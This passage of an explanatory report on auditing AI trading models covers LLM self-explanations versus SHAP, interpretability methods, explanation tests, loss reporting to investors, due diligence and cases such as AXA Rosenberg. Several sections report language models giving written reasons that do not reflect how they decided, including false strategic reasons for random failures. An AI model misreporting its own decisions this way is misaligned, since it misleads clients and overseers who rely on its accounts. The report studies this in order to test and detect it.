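| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so two of the models were close to chance or below it. In the bankruptcy task, Qwen was wrong even about its most important feature, labelling the effect positive when SHAP showed it was strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the features' names. A word such as "profit" or "cash" sounds favourable, whatever role the figure plays in the estimate.

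The study has limits as evidence about trading. Its models are far weaker than today's best and were not much better than chance at the tasks. The questions were about features in general, not the particular decisions a trading system explains. The SHAP values were estimated from small samples, so errors in them may account for some of the disagreement. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on loan defaults, also found that self-explanations often failed to match SHAP.

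Ross and Lo studied newer models on a task closer to fund management in *One Size Fits None* (2026). They gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 the profiles of 1,000 invented clients, and asked each model to build a portfolio from 20 products and explain how the client's profile drove it. They then trained simple models to predict the allocations from the profiles. In those simple models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for the allocation to shares with GPT-4o, and 54% to 69% with the GPT-5.4 versions. Income had very little influence.

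Ross and Lo did not check whether the written reasons admitted this, so their study does not measure faithfulness. It does show that the quality of the writing reveals little about how the model decided. When GPT-5.4 Mini had to search the web first, two other language models acting as judges preferred its new explanations for depth in 85% of comparisons, but the weight on risk tolerance for shares also rose from 54% to 63%. A client reading the longer explanation would probably have thought the model had considered more of their circumstances.

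Training can widen the gap between the reasons a language model writes and how it makes decisions. Ren and colleagues point out that when developers reward a model for profitable trades, the reward also shapes the reasoning it writes, so the text is not a record of how it decided. A written reason may still be true, but a fund has no grounds for presenting it to a client as the cause of a trade until someone has tested it.

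### Examining a language model's internal workings

Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, examines the calculations that produce a model's text rather than the text itself. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays apply it to financial text in *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of LLMs in Finance* (2025), which the trade publication Risk.net carried in September 2026. They present their work as the first application in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed the method for financial services.

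A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. One technique Tatsat and Shater used, the logit lens, converts each layer's activations into a guess at the next word. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, an unfinished sentence saying that with good earnings a company's stock price "will likely". The early layers favoured "fall" over "rise". The middle layers favoured "rise", and this preference was strongest near the final layer.

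The logit lens is purely observational, so it cannot show which parts of the model caused the answer. To find those parts, the researchers used patching. They ran the model on a correct sentence, such as one in which steady revenue growth raises a stock price, and on a corrupted version in which the growth lowers the price. They then copied activations from the correct run into the corrupted one, one piece at a time. If copying a piece makes the right answer much more likely, that piece matters to the answer. In GPT-2, the most influential pieces were in layers 8 and 10, while some in layer 9 made the right answer less likely.

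Both techniques locate a calculation without giving its meaning. A single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated ideas, so Tatsat and Shater also used sparse autoencoders, mainly on Google's Gemma models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a longer list h, most of which is zeros, and then rebuilds them as x′. Training minimises:

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

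The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large or numerous entries in h, and α sets how strongly. Ideally, each entry in h stands for one idea, such as credit risk. To label an entry, researchers can ask another AI model what the texts that most strongly activate it have in common. They can also turn the entry up or down, which is called steering, and see how the original model's output changes.

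Unlike a written reason, these experiments can provide evidence that a particular part of the calculation affected the answer. They are still far from explaining a trade, because completing a sentence about stock prices is much simpler than choosing a position after reading news, accounts and the portfolio's own history. The labels are also interpretations that someone has to check. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that financial firms do not yet use these methods widely. A fund that rents a closed model usually cannot use them, because they require access to the model's internal numbers.

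### How to test an explanation

A firm can test an explanation from any source by checking what else would have to be true if it were correct. For example, if trading volume was the main reason for the forecast for the pump maker, changing the volume input should change the trade.

One way to test an explanation is to change the feature it names. Here, the tester sets trading volume to its average and reruns the same model and optimiser. If the explanation is true, the forecast should fall from 1.5% to about 0.3%, and the weight might then be 0.4% instead of 1.4%. At that weight, the fund would have sold shares that day instead of buying them, since it already held 0.9%. The tester should also change a feature that supposedly hardly mattered, such as the price-to-earnings ratio, and confirm that the trade stays about the same.

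A tester should change closely correlated features together. Suppose a model's forecast is x₁ + x₂, where both features are nearly equal measures of last month's return. Setting only x₁ to zero removes about half the forecast, so the tester might wrongly conclude that last month's return explains only half of it. The tester should also try several realistic replacement values, such as those from similar companies, because using the average may produce a combination of features that no company could have.

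When features interact, as value and momentum did in the two-feature model, the change in the forecast may differ from the SHAP value. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would count as a failure, and check whether interactions explain any gap that appears.

To test a language model's written reason for a trade, the tester removes or reverses the fact given as decisive. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The tester can also add something that should not matter. Ren and colleagues report that models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when it was fake. If a fake rating changes the trade but does not appear in the written reason, the reason is not faithful.

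These tests need many runs because a language model may make different decisions on the same input. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models given identical inputs made the same decision again between 50% and 96% of the time. Suppose a model buys a share in 90 of 100 runs when it sees a favourable headline and in 85 of 100 when it does not. The difference could easily be chance, so a written reason that called the headline decisive would fail the test.

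Tests that delete part of a model's written reasoning also need to control for the change in format. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning changes a model's behaviour by itself, which makes the reasoning look more important than it is. It therefore compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text, and found that the content had a modest but real effect.

The tester retrains the model several times with different seeds and slightly different data, and reruns the explanation each time. Caraker and colleagues suggest five models to detect unstable features and at least 25 to average them. If the pump maker's forecast stays near 1.5% and trading volume is the main reason in 24 of 25 models, the manager can name it with some confidence. If trading volume is the main reason in only 13 models and the number of trades is in the other 12, the manager should report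 the two together as trading activity.

Retraining a model without a feature tests whether other data can replace that feature. Even if a model retrained without one supplier's data makes the same forecast from a second supplier's data, the original model may still have relied on the first supplier's.

**Predicting unseen trades.** A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. Before the next rebalancing, the tester gives one analyst the explanations of past trades and the new features for 100 companies, and asks which forecasts will rise. A second analyst gets the same data without the explanations. If the first analyst gets 75 right and the second gets 60, the explanations probably contain information about the model. If the scores are 62 and 60, the test gives no evidence that they do, however convincing they sound.

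The pattern of results helps to identify the fault:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Changing the named feature barely affects the trade | The model does not rely on the feature, or a correlated feature makes up for it |
| The trade changes as expected, but retrained models give other reasons | The explanation is true of this model only |
| Repeated explanations of the same model differ | The method uses too few samples |
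| The explanation fits past trades but does not help to predict new ones | It is too vague, or it leaves out important interactions |

**An independent tester should check the explanation.** The people who built the model know which trades have tidy explanations and may choose those without meaning to. The tester should choose the trades, the features to change and the pass mark. The tester also needs the exact model version, its settings and the data it received at the time, from records that neither the developers nor the model can alter. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends tying language models' accounts of their trades to such records, because a model may otherwise produce a false strategic reason for a random failure.

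Few trading systems keep the records needed to check an explanation. Ren and colleagues looked for five things in published studies of these systems: time-stamped inputs, the stated reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three. A fund that wants to test its explanations has to start saving these records before the trade, because they may be impossible to reconstruct after a loss.

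## Reporting to investors, above all after losses

Most clients see a monthly or quarterly report, not the model's inputs or test results. They read it most closely after a loss, when the manager is most tempted to offer a comforting explanation.

### What a client report can contain

Suppose the pump maker's fund trails its benchmark by 4.0 percentage points over a year. The report should start by splitting the shortfall among factors, individual companies and trading costs. It should give the fund's average factor exposures for the year and its current ones, because a client deciding whether to stay needs to know what the fund is exposed to from here on.

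The report should then explain the largest active positions and the ones that lost the most. A fixed rule, such as five of each, prevents the manager from choosing the holdings that are easiest to explain. For each position, the report should break down the weight and name the groups of features that mattered most to the forecast. If the reasons have changed since the last report, the manager should say why. Vontobel points out that the explanation for a company's forecast can change because of a change in the company's own figures or in its standing relative to other companies.

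A fund that retrains its model every month need not describe every retraining, but it should list new features, new data suppliers and changes to the optimiser's limits. The manager can measure the effect of a change by continuing to run the old version without trading on it and comparing the results. Similarly, if someone overruled the model during a sell-off, the manager can compare the actual portfolio with the one the model would have held to see whether the override saved the client money or made the loss worse.

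Finally, the report should state what the manager doesn't know, which usually includes how much of the specific return was luck. It should also mention any suspected fault that staff are still investigating.

### Two accounts of the same loss

A weak paragraph about the 4.0 points might read:

> Quantitative strategies had a difficult year. Abrupt rotations and high volatility kept our AI model's signals from paying off. The model has since adapted to the new conditions, and we remain confident in our disciplined process.

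A sound one might read:

> The fund trailed its benchmark by 4.0 points. We lost 2.2 of these because we held more of the previous year's winners than the benchmark did, and those shares fell behind from June. Other factors cost 0.3 points and trading cost 0.3. The remaining 1.2 came from individual companies, and we do not know how much of that was bad luck. In March we added a second supplier of volume data. Without it, the fund would have trailed by 3.6 points. We overrode the model twice, which accounts for 0.1 points of the loss. Our active return had a volatility of 4.3%, close to the 4.5% we forecast. An independent team recalculated our positions on 20 random days and found no errors. The fund still favours recent winners, so it will lose again if they keep falling behind.

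The weak paragraph could describe almost any quantitative fund in almost any bad year, including one with a serious fault in its code. "Adapted" may mean only that the usual monthly retraining took place. The sound paragraph could also contain mistakes, but an allocator with access to the fund's records could find them. It also reports the 0.4 points lost after the March change, which is embarrassing for the manager, although one year is too short to show that the change was a bad idea.

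### What a losing year proves

A loss is weak evidence that a model has stopped working. Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 and a volatility of 10%, so that it beats cash by 7% a year on average. If its yearly returns follow a normal distribution, the chance that it trails cash in any given year is:

Φ(−0.7) ≈ 24%

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies below its average plus z standard deviations. Over ten years, the chance of at least one losing year is 94%. For a fund with a benchmark, the same calculation uses the active return instead of the return above cash.

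Suppose that 100 of 1,000 funds have broken models, meaning models that earn no more than cash on average. A broken model trails cash in half of all years, so in one year about 50 of these funds will trail cash. So will about 218 of the 900 funds whose models work. A client whose fund has just trailed cash for the year therefore has a 19% chance (50 out of 268) of being in a fund with a broken model, up from 10% before the loss.

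| Losing years in a row | Probability if the model works | Probability if it is broken | Chance that it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 50% |

The size of the loss matters too, but less than most clients would expect. A single year 20% below cash would raise the chance that the model is broken from 10% to about 37%. That figure is somewhat too high because it assumes normally distributed returns, and real returns have more extreme years.

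Waiting for more returns to show whether a model works takes too long. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 needs about eight years for its average return to reach a t-statistic of 2, and by then the firm will have replaced the model several times. Using daily returns doesn't shorten the wait, because the precision of an average return depends on the length of the period, not on how often the firm measures returns. A good year is also weak evidence, since a broken model beats cash half the time.

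### Better evidence than the return

The most direct check is to recalculate past positions from stored data, using code that the original programmers did not write. If the two sets of positions differ, one of the programs has a fault, regardless of the fund's returns.

Risk estimates can also be checked much sooner than return estimates. With 250 daily returns, the standard error of a volatility estimate is about 4.5% of its value. If a risk model forecasts volatility of 10% and the fund's actual volatility is 15%, the gap is far too large to be chance. Either the market may have become more turbulent or the risk model may be wrong, and a simple portfolio with similar exposures can help show which. If that portfolio was also 50% more volatile than expected, the market is the more likely cause.

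The fund can compare its forecasts with how the shares of every company it covers performed, including those it hardly held. This removes the effects of portfolio limits and trading costs, but 500 companies do not provide 500 independent tests, because many of their shares move together. A feature that has slowly lost its predictive power in every industry has probably stopped being useful. If the forecasts failed only in one industry during one bad month, chance or a single event is a more plausible explanation.

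A manager can make all of these checks more convincing by telling clients in advance which results would lead the firm to reduce or stop the strategy, because after a loss almost any result can look like a reason to carry on.

### What clients heard in 2026

Quantitative funds had several bad spells in 2026. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) gives Goldman Sachs's estimate that quantitative long-short managers lost around 1% in the first half of January. UBS estimated that funds focused on US shares lost 2.8% over two weeks. The report attributes the losses to crowded positions, which many funds held at once.

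In the middle of the year, similar managers lost 3.1% in one week and 2.1% in the next, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant funds suffer steepest momentum drawdown since 2023 amid factor rotation*. Investors were moving out of AI-related shares that had risen strongly and into cheaper, more defensive ones. Trend-following funds' return for the year also fell, from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in July, according to Goldman figures in Euronext's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance*.

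These explanations describe groups of funds. A client whose fund lost 5% in those two weeks would still need to see the fund's exposures to know whether it lost money for the same reason. An equal loss at a fund with little momentum exposure would need a different explanation.

In early 2026 Nigol Koulajian, the founder of the $2 billion futures fund AlphaQuest, told clients that its models "no longer properly fit the current market regime" and that he was returning their money. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge fund AlphaQuest to close after three-year losing run* (2026) reports that the fund lost 15.2% in 2025 and about 30% from October 2022. It had gained nearly 56% in the 2008 crisis.

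Koulajian blamed the models, which is more candid than blaming the market alone. But "no longer fit" could mean that the patterns the models relied on had disappeared, or that the models had gone through a long unlucky stretch. Over roughly 25 years, the length of time AlphaQuest had traded, even a strategy with a constant Sharpe ratio of 0.7 has about a 23% chance of trailing cash three years in a row at some point. The size of AlphaQuest's losses makes bad luck less likely, but a client would need to see how the forecasts had performed before accepting either explanation.

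### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm, attributed its losses to market volatility when staff already knew its model had a serious error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case in two settled orders, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) and *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). Neither the firm nor Rosenberg, its co-founder and chairman, admitted or denied the findings.

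The firm's system had a risk model, an optimiser and a model that evaluated companies, and it made investment decisions largely without human involvement. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model. Two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser, and nobody independently checked their work. Some parts of the risk model expressed risk in percentages and others in decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals.

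A factor risk of 3% could therefore reach the optimiser as 0.03, a hundredth of its true size. For a fund with a specific risk of 4%, the optimiser would calculate total risk as 4% instead of 5%. It would then do almost nothing to limit a large bet on one industry, and clients were complaining that their portfolios were overexposed to certain industries.

A breakdown of the portfolio weights might have revealed this error, because in a table like the pump maker's, the line for risk shared with other holdings would have been close to zero for every company. SHAP values would not have revealed the error, because it did not affect the forecasts.

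An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the risk model with its planned successor, and urged the firm to fix it at once. Rosenberg told those who knew to keep quiet, including to the chief investment officer, and to leave the error until the new version was ready. In July the firm told a client that market volatility had caused the underperformance, and in August it told another that its controls on factor risk were working. When a director asked about the model's performance in October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

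Staff corrected the error between September and November 2009. Some members of the investment committee approved the correction without knowing there had been an error. The chief executive found out in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him, but the firm did not tell clients until 15 April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at its offices. Its letter to clients said that factor risks had been "significantly underrepresented", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error*. The firm also conceded that it had not reported the problem in a "complete and timely manner", according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*.

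The SEC attributed only part of the underperformance to the error, so the market explanation may have been partly true. It was also very plausible in 2009, just after a financial crisis. It misled clients because it left out the cause the firm could have fixed, and some of them kept losing money because of the error.

Consultants calculated the harm with a method similar to factor attribution. For each month, they estimated how much extra factor exposure the error had given each account, then multiplied this by the factors' returns and the money invested. The total was $216.8 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. The firm repaid this amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry (SEC, 2011).

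The SEC (2012) said these were its first enforcement actions arising from errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with the investigation.

### What a warning excuses

Some managers warn investors about their models in advance. Alpha Architect's *Prospectus* (2024) covers five exchange-traded funds, including the Intelligent Livermore ETF, which combines portfolios built by three large language models. The prospectus warns that the manager may not find or correct errors "for a period of time or at all". Voleon, which runs machine-learning funds, says in its *Disclaimer* that any machine-learning strategy is "highly speculative in nature" and suits only investors who can afford to lose everything.

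Both warn about losses and errors, but neither covers the separate problem that the manager may be unable to explain a trade. A model can work exactly as intended and still be too complicated to explain. Matthew Sargaison of the hedge fund firm Man AHL came closer to acknowledging this in *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a profile for the 2018 Risk Awards. He said that interactions among five or six types of signal become "much harder to explain", and that this is where a firm starts relying on machine learning.

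A clear warning makes it harder for a client to complain later that nobody mentioned the risk, but it does not excuse poor testing or entitle the manager to hide an error that staff have found. The US Investment Advisers Act requires an adviser to disclose all material facts, and AXA Rosenberg's error became material long before clients heard of it. The SEC faulted the firm's research arm for weak controls over its code as well as for the concealment, and two of the provisions that the parent company violated can be violated through negligence alone.

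Law firms that advise fund managers take a similar view of unexplained trades. Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (2025) argues that the more opaque a model is, the harder it is for an adviser to meet its duty to clients. Ropes & Gray's *Meeting the AI Moment in Asset Management* (2025) says managers should be able to explain what their AI can do and where it is vulnerable. It also predicts legal claims over whether disclosures have kept pace with managers' use of AI.

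The law firm Proskauer is more specific, advising that investment staff should be able to say more than "the model likes this stock", including what information the tool uses and how they weigh its output against other analysis. It accepts that some staff will be unable to explain how a tool works, but says they should at least know how to tell when it is not working and when to discount or override it. This advice is not a rule, but a manager of a complex model could realistically follow it.

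The Intelligent Livermore ETF could report more than its warning suggests. An analyst reviews each language model's portfolio and removes shares that do not fit the strategy. Even if nobody can say exactly why a model proposed a share, the manager could tell investors which shares the models proposed, which ones the analyst removed and why the analyst removed them.

### False claims about using AI

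A report can also mislead clients by crediting a model with decisions it did not make. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false and misleading statements about their use of AI.

Delphia said its AI used clients' collective data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI or machine-learning capabilities it claimed, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the allegations. Global Predictions told Bloomberg Law that it had since clarified how its marketing describes its use of AI (*SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims*, 2024).

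A manager can avoid this problem by describing what the model does. A regulator can check a statement such as "A machine-learning model ranks 600 companies each week, and our optimiser uses the rankings to set weights" against the firm's records. The slogan "Our AI finds tomorrow's winners" is a much bigger claim with nothing specific to check, but it may still count as a false statement if the firm has no such model.

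### Explanations and trust

Clients may trust a model more after receiving an explanation, even a false one. CFA Institute warns in its report on explainable AI that users often accept a system's output uncritically and then look for evidence that confirms it. It also notes that there is no standard measure of an explanation's quality, so clients cannot ask for a quality score.

Whether clients stay after a loss is a poor measure of how well the manager explained it. Koulajian said AlphaQuest had seen no material withdrawals during its losing run, and credited this to clients' trust. But AXA Rosenberg gave its clients a false explanation, and many stayed because they believed it, when they would have been better off leaving. Polished writing isn't evidence of a good explanation either, as Ross and Lo found when they tested GPT models.

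A proper experiment would show investors the same loss with an accurate explanation, an equally fluent false one, or none at all, and ask whether they would keep their money in the fund. If both explanations persuaded the same share of investors to stay, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its accuracy. The experiment should include some funds with broken models, because an explanation helps investors only if it makes them more likely to stay in good funds and leave bad ones.

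CFA Institute describes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which a system presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the conclusion to the user. A manager could report a loss in the same way. For the fund that trailed by 4.0 points, the normal volatility and the recalculated positions are evidence of bad luck. If the forecasts had also become less accurate in most industries, that would suggest a failing model. The client should see both kinds of evidence before deciding whether to stay.

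## How investors examine a strategy they cannot fully see into

A client report contains what the manager chooses to include. An allocator can ask for more because it has not yet invested. Its investment due diligence examines whether the strategy is likely to work, and its operational due diligence (ODD) examines the firm's records, controls and staff. The operational team can typically veto an investment, according to *Preparing for ODD*, a guide from the Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), which sets voluntary standards for hedge funds.

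Many allocators start with a standard questionnaire, such as the one from the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds. AIMA's *Due Diligence Questionnaires* describes the questionnaire as an early step that helps investors choose further questions and cross-check information from other sources. Its module on models and systematic trading was optional in the 2019 edition, so an allocator may have to request it. The list of topics in the SBAI's *Guidance* has no heading for AI, and most of the current advice on AI comes from consultants and CFA Institute.

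### Six questions to ask the manager

The manager of the pump maker's fund might answer an allocator's main questions well or evasively:

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model decide? | "It forecasts one-month returns for 600 companies. The optimiser sets the weights, and a trader can delay an order but not cancel it." | "AI is embedded throughout our process." |
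| What data does it use? | "Prices, volumes and accounts from three suppliers. We test it only on figures that investors had at the time." | "A wide range of proprietary and alternative data." |
| Who can change it? | "Four researchers can propose a change. The head of risk must approve it, and we keep every version." | "Our team improves it continuously." |
| How did you test it? | "We tried 140 versions. This one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 in the simulation and 0.8 on data we had set aside." | "Our simulation has a Sharpe ratio of 2.4." |
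| How do you monitor it? | "We compare forecasts with results every week. Two quarters below a fixed level trigger a review, most recently in 2024." | "We watch performance closely." |
| Who can stop it? | "The head of risk or her deputy, without asking the portfolio manager. She last did so in March 2025." | "The model manages its own risk." |

The evasive answers may all be true, but they give an allocator nothing to check.

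When Mercer examines what a model decides, it looks for a clear hypothesis about how AI will improve results and an explanation of why the firm chose this type of model over the alternatives. A claim of "AI-driven outperformance" needs a follow-up question, because only 8% of the managers in Mercer's survey cited better returns as a measurable benefit of AI, while 69% cited operational efficiency.

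Questions about data should cover suppliers, since 58% of those managers used at least some data from vendors. The allocator can ask which supplier's failure would stop the model, and what the firm would do next. CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026) also suggests comparing what the firm spends on data with what it spends on models. At the summit covered in the article, James Hadfield, a senior risk officer, said firms find money for a new AI system much more readily than for cleaning the data it needs.

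Cambridge Associates' *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026) recommends that firms formally approve changes to AI tools, develop them in a separate environment, and record prompt versions, because small changes to a prompt can alter a language model's output. It describes three hedge funds. One gives staff access to AI only through a central system, after they have been trained. Another has a process for evaluating new models and signals before using them, and logs prompts. The third lets staff use personal ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in the investment process, with no policy and no logs. If a client of that fund asked why it had bought a share, the firm might be unable to find out what the AI had told the analyst. However, Cambridge Associates is mainly concerned with leaks of confidential information, so a fund could pass its review even if the fund's model had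 no predictive value.

The number of versions a manager tried matters because the best of many backtests (simulations on past data) will look good by luck. If researchers test 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on ten years of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. With 1,000 strategies, it will be about 1.0. The SBAI's *Backtesting Toolbox* advises investors to ask how many trials the manager ran and whether the manager formed a hypothesis first.

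CFA Institute's *Would the Backtest Survive a Different Specification?* (2026) proposes asking managers what happens to a strategy when they remove one variable. A manager with a strong answer knows which variables matter most and how much performance falls without each, and no single removal ruins the strategy. If a manager can rank the variables but has never formally tested them, CFA Institute considers that a gap to fill but not disqualifying. It is more concerned about managers who avoid the question or whose results collapse without one variable. Managers should remove closely correlated variables together, as when testing an explanation.

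Monitoring should start before a new version controls any money. CFA Institute's checklist in *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* covers how long the firm runs a new AI process alongside the old one and the criteria for passing or failing, which the firm should set in advance.

Mercer's *AI in Operational Due Diligence* also covers what happens when systems fail. The allocator should ask who last stopped the model, when and why. A firm that has never needed to stop its model can still show when it last rehearsed doing so, and whether it can close positions by hand.

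### Secrecy and its compromises

Managers have a good reason to refuse some questions, because other investors who learn a signal and trade on it can move prices until it earns little or nothing. CFA Institute cites research by McLean and Pontiff, who found that the returns of published predictors were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. The first drop may reflect luck in the original data, so the other 32 points are a rough measure of how much disclosure reduces returns. Telling one allocator under a confidentiality agreement should reduce them far less, since publication informs every investor at once.

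Managers also need to keep less secret than some of them claim. They can tell an allocator who approves changes, how many versions the firm tried and who can stop trading, all without revealing anything about the signal. A manager who answers only that something is proprietary is being evasive. In *Preparing for ODD*, the SBAI advises managers who withhold something to explain why and to offer other evidence that they control it properly.

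One compromise is a separately managed account, in which the manager trades securities that the investor owns. The investor can see every position daily, set its own limits and withdraw the manager's authority to trade. The manager doesn't have to reveal how the model chooses positions, but this doesn't protect the signal completely. A year of daily weights in 600 companies gives the investor about 150,000 data points, which may be enough to train a model that imitates the manager's.

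The manager can forbid this by contract or send the positions late. A two-week delay protects a signal that forecasts the next five days but leaves the investor unable to react to a dangerous position. Alternatively, an independent risk service can receive the positions daily and report only the fund's exposures and any breaches of its limits to the investor.

Another compromise is an on-site inspection, where visitors read documents they cannot take away and watch staff operate the system. The SBAI regards reading documents on site as a last resort, because visitors learn more from a meeting they have prepared for. It prefers demonstrations on the live system using recent trades. Visitors should also talk to the people who run the process every day, who may describe it differently from the sales presentation.

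Investors who visit a manager to inspect a strategy still need the expertise to understand it. Marcus Storr, who selected hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, said in Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), "We can't judge the codes." He judged a firm's set-up and research capacity instead. An allocator in this position can hire a specialist who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the code and passes on only conclusions. Such a reviewer could have found AXA Rosenberg's error, in which code failed to convert decimals to percentages, without revealing to clients how the firm valued companies. The allocator should choose the reviewer and set the questions, since a reviewer paid by the manager has a reason to be lenient.

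Fund administrators, who calculate a fund's value and keep its records, can confirm some of what the manager reports. The SBAI calls it a significant red flag if a manager denies an investor access to the fund's administrator.

### Tests that need no source code

An allocator can ask the manager to reproduce a past trade. The allocator picks a company and a date during the visit, so the manager cannot prepare, and the manager reruns the model version used that day on the data stored that day. For the pump maker, the rerun should give a forecast of 1.5%, a weight of 1.4% and an order for €5 million of shares. The allocator compares the order with the broker's record, which the manager does not control.

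The first rerun might not match the original result because of the late data file, and that mismatch would lead the allocator to the missing sign-off. A match would show that the firm keeps proper records, but not whether the model is useful. Once the results match, the manager can change one feature and run the model again to test whether an explanation is faithful.

A language model's answers vary between runs, so firms often cannot reproduce them exactly. CFA Institute recommends that firms instead disclose which steps the AI handled, which ones people handled and how they checked the output. An allocator can also ask for the original output and a set of reruns, to see how often the model makes the same trade.

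A second test compares live results with the earlier simulation. The SBAI's *Backtesting Toolbox* asks managers to separate simulated results, live results and "ghost" results, which show how each retired version of the model would have performed if the firm had kept it. Without this separation, a manager could replace the model after every bad year, simulate the new version over the whole period, and present a history with no bad years.

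Live results are usually much worse than simulated ones. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied about 215 rule-based strategies from 17 investment banks, whose simulations averaged 10.7 years, according to Alpha Architect (2018). The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% once the strategies went live, so a simulated 1.5 would become about 0.4. CXO Advisory notes that the fall was at least 50% in every asset class, which makes the industry's usual halving of simulated Sharpe ratios too generous. These were not machine-learning funds, but Sharpe ratios fell by over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, so there is little reason to discount a complex model's simulated results less.

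Comparing simulated and real returns is most sensitive when both cover the same dates. Suppose the simulation earns 6% over a year and the real account earns 4%. Both hold nearly the same shares, so market movements mostly cancel out, and the gap might have a volatility of only 1% a year. A gap of two points would have a t-statistic of 2 after one year. Possible causes include overrides, late orders and higher trading costs than the manager assumed. The simulation may also have bought shares at the closing price it used to make the forecast, which no real fund could do.

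Investors can use holdings to check whether a fund follows its stated style. If a manager claims to buy cheap companies and hold them for six months, the fund should have a positive exposure to value and fairly low turnover. A fund that replaces 5% of its holdings each day keeps a share for an average of about 20 trading days, or one month, not the six months claimed. There may be an innocent reason for the mismatch, such as a new limit that forced many trades, but the manager should be able to explain it and show when it started.

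The SBAI also suggests that investors choose some of the simulation's settings themselves. For example, they might ask the manager to train the model on seven years of data instead of ten, or to trade a day later. If the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.0, the result does not depend much on the manager's choices. If it falls to 0.2, the manager may have picked the one version that happened to work. Even reasonable choices can change results considerably. In a study that CFA Institute describes, more than 160 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data, and their results varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty in each result.

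### How long a track record needs to be

Some investors would rather ignore the model and judge the manager by returns. For returns above cash, the t-statistic depends only on the Sharpe ratio and the length of the track record:

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

If returns match their true average, reaching a t-statistic of 2 therefore takes (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years. By chance, half of skilled managers would still be below 2 at that point, so the table also shows how long it takes for 80% of them to reach it.

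| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach 2 with average luck | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

A fund that retrains its model every month would use 192 versions in 16 years, so the investor would be judging the firm's research process rather than the current model.

Even a t-statistic of 2 is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because allocators mostly meet managers with good records, and about 23 of every 1,000 managers with no skill will reach that level by luck. Returns can provide conclusive evidence quickly if a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 2, but if it is 0.5, an investor has to decide whether to invest, and several times whether to stay, long before the returns are conclusive. Until then, the investor has to rely mainly on what the manager can explain and demonstrate.

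### VWM and Tyndaris

A dispute over an AI-run account shows what can go wrong when the investor and the manager have different ideas of what the system decides. In March 2017 Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris told Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong tycoon, about a fund that would use AI to make all its investments. A supercomputer called K1 would analyse news and social media to gauge investors' mood, then trade futures on US shares. Li's company, VWM, wanted a strategy with no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

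Costa shared simulations with double-digit returns, according to Insurance Journal, and Li eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion. Of this, $250 million was Li's own cash and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup. The account started trading in December 2017.

On 14 February 2018 K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, predicting that the index would rise. The index fell after US inflation came in higher than expected, triggering a stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses, and then recovered within hours. The stop-loss was only 1.4%, but because the trade used borrowed money, the $20.5 million loss was about 8% of Li's own cash.

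VWM lost about $22 million in total and demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris sued in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented K1, according to *AI-powered investments* (2019), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Tyndaris denied exaggerating what K1 could do and argued that it had never guaranteed a profit.

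| Subject | Li's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss | K1 would set it each day using deep learning. | Costa said he had told Li that humans would set it. |
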